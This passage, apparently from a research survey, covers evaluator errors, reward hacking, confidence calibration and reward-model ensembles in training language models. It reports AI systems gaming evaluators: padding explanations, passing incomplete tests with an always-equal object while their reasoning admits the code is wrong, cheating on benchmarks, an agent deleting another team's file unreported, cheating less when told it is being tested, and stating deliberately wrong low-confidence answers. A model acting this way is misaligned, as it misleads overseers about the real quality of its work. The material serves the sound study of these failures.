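Before training, the researchers measured each evaluator's *selection error*, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations of different quality, with ties counting as half. An evaluator that chose at random would have a selection error of 0.5. The test needed no trained policy because it used explanations the researchers had built to be accurate, incomplete, padded or wrong.

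| Evaluator | Defect | Selection error | Quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | Ignores the cited reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall only | Doesn't penalize irrelevant features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noisy reading, 15% | Misreads which features the answer cites | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
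| Coarse categories | Confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the current rules | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Extracts the cited features with a language model | 0.090 | 0.865 |

Where the table gives two results, they come from separate training runs. The figure for outdated rules depends on which rule is missing. The judge's figure comes from a later test on the training rule lists.

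### Padding, saturation, dilution and harmless gaps

The sufficiency evaluator gives full marks to any set of features that settles the decision, even if some of them are irrelevant, so the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In the main run, its proxy score on the test requests reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5, even though the explanations became shorter. The recall-only evaluator had the same weakness and also led to padding, with a proxy score of 0.974 and a true quality of 0.692. Padding works on every request, so this error, like the length rule, is shared across questions.

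The decision-only evaluator soon saturated, giving every answer full marks because the model almost always stated the right decision. In 137 of the 150 steps, rewards within a group did not differ, so there was no training signal. Quality ended at 0.714, close to where it started. A developer would have seen a perfect score throughout and no sign that the model had stopped learning to explain itself.

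**Dilution.** Noise weakened the useful signal. Quality ended at 0.821 when the evaluator misread 5% of features, 0.678 at 15% and 0.641 at 30%. With ten features, a 15% chance of misreading each one alters 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, of explanations. The 15% evaluator scored the policy at only 0.515 during training, below its actual quality. Randomly flipping right-or-wrong labels was harmless because the flips average out to a scaled-down copy of the true reward. Misreading features changes the list used to calculate precision and recall, and the resulting reward does not have to average out that way.

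The optimizer also affected the outcome. An earlier run with 15% noise and no cap on update size collapsed to a quality of 0.083.

Evaluators with coarse categories or outdated rules often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly. Group-based training mostly uses rankings, so quality rose nearly as much as with exact scores, though one coarse-category run fell slightly outside the range the researchers had predicted for a harmless evaluator. The single language-model judge, tested in one run, also did no measurable harm. Its average scores were too high early in training, and the researchers had informally expected the policy to exploit this, but its low selection error correctly predicted a good result.

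### Predicting damage before training

An evaluator is optimistic if its scores are too high on average and pessimistic if they are too low. Arunkumar and colleagues found that across 13 runs the loss in true quality, relative to exact scoring, was roughly

k × selection error × share of steps that provided a signal,

with k equal to 1.81 for optimistic evaluators and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. If selection error were 0.2 and 60% of steps provided a signal, an optimistic evaluator would cost about 0.22 and a pessimistic one about 0.09. Their explanation is that optimism rewards a bad habit the policy can learn, whereas pessimism mostly withholds credit for good answers.

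They advise developers to prefer pessimistic evaluators when no accurate one is available. The final results support this less clearly than the formula does. The pessimistic evaluator, with noisy reading at 15%, had about the same selection error as the optimistic, recall-only one, and both left the policy at a similar quality. The recall-only evaluator provided a signal at only half the steps, while the noisy one provided a signal at every step, so the recall-only evaluator did more damage per step with a signal but not more in total. Pessimism did have one clear advantage, since its low scores would not have convinced a developer that training had succeeded.

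Other findings differ on which errors are worse. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which randomly rejecting right answers to school mathematics problems did more harm than randomly accepting wrong ones. They also cite work by Egashira and colleagues, who introduced systematic errors into arithmetic checking. The effects ranged from slower learning to collapse, and the overall error rate did not predict which would occur. This supports distinguishing the rate of errors from their direction.

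The pattern partly replicated in a second implementation with other models and settings. Training on the sufficiency score produced lower quality than exact scoring in all ten new runs, and the difference was clear in seven. Optimistic evaluators again appeared to do more damage for a given selection error, although the estimated ratio of 3.2 had an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

The size of the damage did not replicate. Training on the sufficiency evaluator lowered quality by 0.218 in the original runs but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. Changes in numerical precision, the number of trainable parameters and the length of training did not explain the difference. The model's starting skill did affect whether padding did harm. Every model trained on the sufficiency score learned to cite more features, but a weaker version of Phi-3.5-mini lost only 0.017 in quality, while a better-prepared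 version lost 0.087. Developers can therefore use a selection-error test to identify an evaluator that may cause harm, but they can't yet use it to forecast how much quality a particular model will lose.

The harm from padding also depends on the task. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the trained models on real access rules published by software projects. The model trained on the sufficiency score still cited almost every feature, yet it had the highest combined score, 0.779, against 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained on exact scores. The intervals overlapped, so this doesn't show that padding helped. But a developer who looked only at the combined score could have chosen the padded model.

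### Learning what the evaluator accepts

A policy can learn about its evaluator before it starts to exploit the evaluator often. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs, using incomplete tests with three known loopholes. One loophole let the model return an object that compares as equal to anything, so it always matches the expected answer. The same trick works on many problems, so the evaluator's error is shared across questions.

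The programs' pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%. On the complete tests, it peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. At regular points in training, Beigi and colleagues showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how it might pass without being correct. Two other language models graded the replies. The model first became better at judging correctness, then at predicting whether the tests would accept a program, and then at describing exploits. All three abilities improved before hacking became frequent, and high scores on these questions predicted later hacking even while hacking was still rare.

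When the researchers switched to the complete tests, visible hacking fell but the abilities remained, and hacking returned quickly when they restored the incomplete tests. In one series of examples, the model's reasoning at step 40 presented the always-equal object as a valid solution. At step 140, the model wrote in its reasoning that the object did not solve the problem but would pass the tests, then submitted it.

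### Cheating in released models

Released models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

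These figures measure cheating on tasks, not false confidence. An agent may cheat while correctly judging that its work is wrong, as the programming model did at step 140, and one that never cheats may still be almost certain of a false answer because training rewarded that answer. The tests also don't show how much of the difference between models comes from the evaluators used to train them.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the setting. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on six leading models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. A third cheated in the first round, before seeing any other agent's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a small, tentative test that added one sentence telling Anthropic's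 Claude Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate in that environment fell from 34% to 7%.

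## What it means for the agent to be confidently wrong

The four-step argument ends with a policy that grows confident in wrong answers, meaning that it gives those answers more and more often. Researchers also use the word "confidence" for two other quantities. In the counting problem, where the right answer is 400, the three could be:

- the policy's probability for an answer, which is 0.3 if three in ten of its solutions end in 500
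- the value it predicts for a branch, such as an estimate that a half-finished solution has a 0.8 chance of turning out right
- the confidence it states in words, such as "I am 90% sure"

Training can raise any one of these without raising the others, so a report that a model has become overconfident means little unless the researchers say which one they measured.

### How the three come apart

A chess program with only one legal move plays it with probability 1, even if the move loses and the program's value estimate is close to −1. If an evaluator starts to overrate every move in a position by the same amount, the predicted value rises, but the program still chooses the same move. A developer could also train a language model to end every reply with "I am 99% sure" without changing its answers or how often it gives each one.

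A language model's stated confidence is often much higher than its accuracy or token probabilities suggest (a token is a word or part of a word). *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared all three on the same questions for several models. Stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and it was 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by the token probabilities.

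A policy that always gives the same answer may still report doubt. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model diagnosing an underweight patient who has a fever and is coughing up blood. The model assigns a 40% chance to tuberculosis and 30% each to pneumonia and bronchitis. If a policy may name only one illness and earns a reward only for the right one, it does best to answer tuberculosis every time. It would then give the same diagnosis in all of a hundred samples, but in each one it could accurately report a 40% chance of being right.

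Even the policy's probability is hard to measure. A developer can sample many solutions and count how many end in 500, or read the probability the model gives to the tokens it writes, and the results can differ greatly. Once the model has written out reasoning that leads to 500, it will write "500" next with a probability near 1, although only three in ten of its lines of reasoning lead there. The probability of the whole text can instead be misleadingly low. If the model has a thousand equally likely ways to word a correct solution, each has a probability of at most 0.001.

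Earlier studies disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the answer to this question can depend on how the two are compared, even when the model's answers stay the same.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it holds at 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

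ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Here is an example with 100 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.25 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.185.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The model in the table got 65 of its 100 answers right, so if it had stated 65% confidence every time, its ECE would be zero. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Constant confidence gives an AUROC of 0.5, and the model in the table scores 0.55, which is hardly better.

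ECE can also fall while the model's confidence stays the same. A model whose confidence is 95% on every answer has an ECE of 0.55 if 40% of its answers are right and 0.25 if 70% are.

### Why rewarding correctness doesn't teach doubt

If a model has a 60% chance of being right, and training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is 0.6 whether it states its confidence as 60%, as 99% or not at all. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this reward as only weakly resistant to dishonest confidence. Stating confidence honestly maximizes expected reward, but so does stating any other confidence.

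The same reward discourages a policy from spreading its probability over several answers. In the medical example, answering tuberculosis every time earns 0.40 on average, while giving the three illnesses in proportion to their chances earns 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.34. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, state that every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single written solution. This isn't true if several solutions are correct, because any mixture of them earns the same full reward as one alone.

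Training on correctness may raise the model's stated confidence. In group-based reinforcement learning, every token of a reply normally receives the same advantage, including the tokens that state the model's confidence. If the model writes "95%" more often after right answers than after wrong ones, rewarding right answers also makes "95%" more probable. Because the network uses the same parameters for every question, it may then write "95%" more often after wrong answers too.

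### Agreement after training has rewarded it

Developers often use agreement among a model's samples as a sign that an answer is right. This is useful but imperfect. In an experiment in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a model produced the right answer at least once on 6.6% of the MATH-500 problems, but a wrong answer got more votes.

Majority-vote reward makes agreement much less informative. Suppose a policy faces 100 questions. On 50 of them, it gives its most common answer 90% of the time, and that answer is right on 45. On the other 50, it gives its most common answer 60% of the time, and that answer is right on 30. Agreement is perfectly calibrated here, since 90% agreement goes with 90% accuracy and 60% agreement with 60% accuracy.

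If vote training then raises every favourite answer to nearly 100%, the average accuracy of a single reply improves from 67% to 75%. But all 100 questions then show the same agreement, so agreement no longer separates reliable answers from doubtful ones, and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.25. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they all repeat the answer that training rewarded.

This kind of training can still produce large accuracy gains. *CoRE* (2026) reports that majority-vote training raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points across 42 combinations of model and benchmark. Adding the model's confidence and the similarity between its solutions to the reward raised the gain to 21.7 points.

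### Overconfidence with correct labels

Several 2026 studies measured calibration after reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on 500 multiple-choice commonsense questions. They used the probability of the final answer token as the model's confidence. The table gives accuracy, then expected calibration error (ECE), on new questions from the same dataset.

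| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.5%, 0.30 | 73.7%, 0.24 | 68.6%, 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.0%, 0.21 | 81.8%, 0.17 | 79.1%, 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5%, 0.17 | 83.8%, 0.15 | 81.3%, 0.06 |

Reinforcement learning lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) slightly, but mostly because accuracy rose. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For the smallest model, that sum was about 97% before training and 98% after.

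Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the correct answer, gave much better calibration but smaller gains in accuracy. However, the supervised models answered directly while the others reasoned first, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute much of the overconfidence to the reasoning. By the time the model reaches the answer token, it is only copying a conclusion it has already written.

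Stated confidence shows a similar pattern. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and on programming, with three runs of each. With mathematics training, accuracy on mathematics tests rose from 43.9% to 70.6% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.47 to 0.20. The model trained on programming scored 56.4% on the same tests, with an ECE of 0.34. Accuracy and ECE add up to about 0.9 in all three cases, so the model seems to have stated roughly 90% confidence on average, whether it was right on 44%, 56% or 71% of the problems.

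Confidence did rise in other experiments. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tested the same model on 16 benchmarks after training it on mathematics. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.34 to 0.32 on the eight mathematical benchmarks. On the other eight, which tested general knowledge and reasoning, accuracy fell from 45.4% to 43.9% and ECE rose from 0.47 to 0.52.

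Results conflict on how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC for stated confidence on mathematics rose from 0.64 to 0.78 in the experiments by Fan and colleagues but fell from 0.61 to 0.53 in those by Ma and colleagues. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, instead used a measure based on the probability the model assigns to its own text, and found that ranking steadily worsened as accuracy rose. They tested whether it could separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which is harder than separating easy questions from hard ones.

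All these studies used reference answers or program tests as labels. In the four that measured ECE, the models were already overconfident before this training began. Wang, Lou and colleagues instead describe base models as well calibrated and attribute the overconfidence to the training method. Either way, overconfidence can appear even when the labels are correct, so it is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. Reward hacking also requires an evaluator error that the policy can exploit.

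### A superhuman program that misjudged its own position

In Go, the rules determine the result of every game exactly, and the best programs play far above human level. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by self-play as AlphaZero did, training its value estimate to predict game results.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million. The opponent lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by steering it into positions with a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo badly misjudged.

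In these games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the group. This is false confidence in the second sense, a predicted value that is far too high.

Exact results didn't prevent the error, because self-play seldom reached such positions. Expected calibration error is an average over the positions in a test. If one position in 100,000 is of this kind, a completely wrong estimate there adds at most 0.00001 to the average, so KataGo could have been almost perfectly calibrated on its own games.

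The labels are also a problem, even though every result was recorded correctly. A self-play result shows who won between two copies of the same program, not who would have won with the best play. If neither copy notices that a group is in danger, the group survives and the result confirms the mistaken estimate. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest self-play as a likely cause for a related reason: an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

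KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions of this kind, and later increased the share to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo learned to beat the original opponent. But after the opponent was trained further, it won 47% of 400 games against a defended version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions and two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained new opponents against each program, with these results:

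| Program | Positions searched per move | Games won by the new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four opponents used variations of the original weakness. Human players can easily learn to defend against these, but the programs didn't generalize from the variations they had trained on to new ones. The defences increased the computation needed for attacks, and searching more usually helped the programs. For example, another opponent beat the nine-round program in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096.

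Ordinary opponents are unlikely to find such positions. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years, apparently without anyone exploiting the weakness. But a search for high values can resemble the trained opponent more than an ordinary player, because it may seek out the rare branches that the evaluator overrates.

### Paying for honest confidence

A developer can give a language model a reason to express doubt by making the reward depend on its stated confidence. Puri and colleagues describe a method called RLCR, which subtracts a penalty known as the Brier score from the usual reward. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states confidence c, the reward is

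z − (c − z)².

Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 95%, it earns 0.9975 when right and −0.9025 when wrong, for an average of 0.24. If it states 60%, it earns 0.84 or −0.36, for an average of 0.36. No other confidence does better. For a true chance p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²,

and only the last term depends on c. It is zero when c equals p. A rule that makes honesty the single best choice in this way is called a strictly proper scoring rule.

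If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so it also does best by choosing its most likely answer. In the medical example, tuberculosis earns an expected 0.16 and pneumonia 0.09. The ideal policy under this reward still answers tuberculosis every time, but it states 40% confidence. Calibration rewards therefore correct the confidence the model reports, but they don't stop the policy from concentrating on one answer.

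The reward for being right is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, an honest attempt at 60% confidence loses 0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence loses nothing. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and found it on practical datasets. It can also happen when correct answers are rewarded, if the penalty is too heavy. With a penalty of k times the Brier score, an honest attempt at confidence p earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. If k is 3 and p is 0.3, the attempt earns −0.33, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that the Brier reward avoids this problem for all values of p only if k is at most 1.

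### Training the answer and the confidence separately

A reward that combines correctness and calibration can make the task harder to learn. Right answers usually come with higher confidence, so making them more probable also raises the model's average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, better calibration requires lowering that average. Ma and colleagues prove that the two training signals conflict in this case.

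The training method DCPO rewards correctness and calibration separately. The model writes its reasoning and answer first, then its confidence. The correctness reward affects only the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward affects only the confidence. The target for the confidence is a weighted average of the whole group's accuracy and the correctness of the individual answer. If five of eight answers are right and the two have equal weight, the target is 0.81 for each right answer and 0.31 for each wrong one. Including the group's accuracy makes the target less noisy than a plain 1 or 0.

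Three studies compared these methods on Qwen3-8B. Each cell gives accuracy, then the ECE of stated confidence.

| Study and test | Correctness reward only | Brier-based reward (RLCR) | Separate training (DCPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 57.4%, 0.37 | 56.5%, 0.14 | 60.8%, 0.13 |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | 70.6%, 0.20 | 68.2%, 0.16 | 72.2%, 0.22 |
| Fan and colleagues, programming | 58.1%, 0.18 | 55.3%, 0.08 | 57.6%, 0.15 |
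| Wang, Luo and colleagues, mathematics | 64.2%, 0.32 | 65.3%, 0.14 | 64.7%, 0.12 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, other subjects | 43.9%, 0.52 | 44.0%, 0.31 | 44.0%, 0.32 |

The Brier-based reward improved calibration in every row but lowered accuracy by up to 2.8 points. The drop can be larger on a single benchmark. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 40.0% to 32.8%, although that test has only 30 problems. Separate training never lowered accuracy by more than half a point in these comparisons, but its calibration was less consistent, and in one row it was slightly worse than with no calibration reward. Asking the model to state its confidence may also lower accuracy. In the first study, the model trained only on correctness averaged 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence, three points more than when it did.

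Both methods can reward only the confidence levels that the model writes. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that three models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their replies, even though many of their answers were wrong. A model that almost never writes "30%" rarely gets to learn when 30% is appropriate. After training with the Brier-based reward, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was about 39 points lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

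They therefore added a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning that taught the model to use the whole range of confidence values, with targets based on how often it had solved each question. This lowered the ECE of RLCR from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects, and accuracy rose slightly. Fan and colleagues read confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens instead of from a written number. When they trained their model on programming and tested it on mathematics, its ECE was 0.12, compared with 0.17 for RLCR.

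A model can also indicate uncertainty by listing several answers. Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three diagnoses with a confidence for each. This model found more of the correct diagnoses than one trained with RLCR to give a single diagnosis, but its first choice was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the RLCR model. On programming tasks, the same approach raised first-choice accuracy from 27% to 48%.

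### Calibrated to the wrong label

Calibration rewards are distorted by any error in the correctness label. In the derivation of the Brier score, p is the chance that the evaluator marks the answer as right, which may differ from the chance that it is right. Suppose an evaluator accepts every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the confidence with the highest expected reward is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72%. If the answer key for the counting problem mistakenly lists 500, an agent that answers 500 gets the highest reward by stating 100% confidence.

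Such errors can enter through ordinary training pipelines. *CALIBER* (2026), a method for calibrating confidence before and after reasoning, checks mathematical answers with fixed rules and symbolic algebra, but falls back on a language-model judge when those fail. The problem is more severe with majority-vote reward. If all the samples agree, a calibration reward based on the vote would favour 100% confidence even when the shared answer is wrong.

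A developer who measures expected calibration error (ECE) with the same faulty labels will not see the problem. The model that states 72% confidence would appear perfectly calibrated, because the evaluator accepts 72% of those answers. To detect the error, the developer would have to check a sample of the answers without relying on the evaluator.

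## What an ensemble of evaluators can and cannot fix

A developer who doubts one evaluator can use an *ensemble*, a group of evaluators whose scores are combined into one. If one reward model overrates a solution because of some accident in its training, others may score that solution correctly and outweigh the mistake. Search and training work as before, with the combined score as the proxy score.

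Averaging helps much more when the evaluators' errors are independent. In the earlier shrinkage example, quality had a variance of 1 and noise a variance of 3, so only a quarter of a score advantage was real. Averaging five evaluators with independent errors cuts the noise variance to 0.6, which raises the real share to 1/1.6, or about 63%. The highest-scoring of 10 branches is then better than the average branch by 1.2 instead of 0.8, and its score exceeds its quality by 0.7 instead of 2.3.

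### Four rules and four winners

The simplest combined score is the mean. The median, or middle score, doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest scores are. The minimum uses only the lowest score. A fourth rule subtracts k times the standard deviation from the mean, which lowers a branch's score when the evaluators score it differently.

These rules can all choose different branches. Here five evaluators score four solutions from 0 to 10, and k is 1.

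| Solution | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 7, 3, 3 | 6.6 | 7 | 3 | 3.5 |
| B | 8, 8, 8, 3, 2 | 5.8 | 8 | 2 | 3.1 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| D | 7, 7, 7, 7, 4 | 6.4 | 7 | 4 | 5.2 |

Selecting by the mean gives A, by the median B, by the minimum C and by the penalized mean D. If k is 2, D's penalized mean falls to 4.0 and that rule gives C instead.

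The minimum and the penalized mean avoid a wrong answer if two evaluators gave A low scores because it is missing a step. But if A is a correct but unusual solution that those evaluators scored low by mistake, the same rules discard the best branch.

### Five reward models instead of one

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimization in language models. Following the design of Gao and colleagues, the researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to stand in for true quality and trained five smaller proxies on its labels. The proxies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Their penalized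 rule subtracted a multiple of the variance of the proxies' scores, rather than the standard deviation, from the mean score.

In searches of up to 12,500 answers, neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. All three rules still beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% in final quality with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

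Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it but did not stop it until the researchers added a small penalty on KL divergence, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing it took a weight of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably.

Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five reward models disagreed about the policy's answers. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean apparently exploited large errors in individual reward models, since one model's large error can still raise the mean.

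Adding a fourth member to the ensemble helped noticeably, but a fifth added little. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that an ensemble of three scoring heads on one shared network also reduced overoptimization, with little extra computation.

However, the conditions favoured ensembles because random label flips don't push reward models towards any particular kind of bad answer, whereas a bias shared by many human raters would.

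### One formula for three of the rules

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty look like separate inventions, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. Imagine an opponent who wants an answer to look as bad as possible and may change how much weight each evaluator gets. The opponent pays a price for moving away from equal weights, equal to β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the equal ones. The opponent's best choice gives an evaluator with score r a weight proportional to e^(−r/β). With m evaluators, the combined score, including the price, is then

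−β · log[(e^(−r₁/β) + … + e^(−r_m/β)) / m].

When β is very large, the penalty for changing the weights keeps them equal, so the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score and the formula gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. In the table above, the formula picks A when β is 100, D when β is 1 and C when β is 0.5. The median is not a special case of the formula.

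The variance penalty can be too large when the scores are far from normally distributed. Solution A's scores have a variance of 9.84, so with β equal to 1 the penalty reduces its score to 1.7, although no evaluator gave it less than 3. The exact formula gives 3.9. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because the finer shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% of its value with five evaluators.

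Reversing the signs in the formula gives an optimistic rule, which raises an answer's score when the evaluators disagree. This can make sense during a search, where dropping a good branch may do more harm than keeping a bad one a little longer.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models*, used disagreement among a verifier's ten scoring heads to keep doubtful branches in the search. At each step, the search repeatedly drew a random combination of heads and kept the branch that scored highest under that combination, so a branch with a middling average and a wide spread sometimes survived. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 16 finished solutions included a right one for 90.5% of problems, compared with 85.8% when the search used only the average score. That brought guided search about level with repeated sampling, at 90.8%. But keeping doubtful branches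 helps only if the search can produce several solutions. With one solution per problem, the method got 67.8% of problems right, compared with 75.4% for ordinary search.

### Agreement on familiar answers

The five reward models in Coste and colleagues' 2023 experiment all started from the same pretrained network, one already trained on general text. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much this shared starting point matters. They pretrained five networks with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stick to the facts of the article. Unlike Coste and colleagues, they used human judgments as training data.

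The 25 models performed almost identically on new examples similar to their training data. The largest agreed with human preferences about Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two of them each picked the best of 64 summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 26% if they didn't.

The reward models also differed in how highly they scored the winning summaries. A large reward model scored its own best-of-64 summaries 2.21 points higher than average ones. The improvement was 1.96 points when measured by reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 when measured by those from other runs, so about a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared with a different pretraining run. Reinforcement learning made the scores differ more, especially when the penalty on KL divergence was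 weak.

Reward models trained on comparisons are also harder to combine because their scores can have different baselines. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one question changes none of its preferences, so two models can agree perfectly and still give different scores. An ensemble that takes the minimum score might then always use the model with the lowest baseline. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that kept the average of the two scores in each comparison near zero.

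The next table shows how often a larger reward model scored the ensemble's choice among 64 Reddit summaries higher than a summary from the starting policy. When a single reward model made the choice, the average rate was 85.3%.

| Combining rule | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
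| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

Varying the evaluators' pretraining helped more than any change to the rule for combining their scores, and the plain mean did best. The cautious rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on this task. They made more difference in Coste and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because those experiments searched 12,500 answers rather than 64, which finds rarer errors, and because a quarter of their labels were wrong.

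Ensembles of reward models with varied pretraining reduced overoptimization in reinforcement learning but did not prevent it. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts using their smallest reward models, then scored the policies with a larger one. Weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the score by 1.39 points for a policy trained with a single reward model, 0.92 with an ensemble that shared pretraining and 0.45 with an ensemble that had varied pretraining. Both ensembles used the mean of their members' scores.

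### Habits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained policies had changed that the human preferences did not justify. They found the same changes whether the policy had trained against one reward model or an ensemble with varied pretraining:

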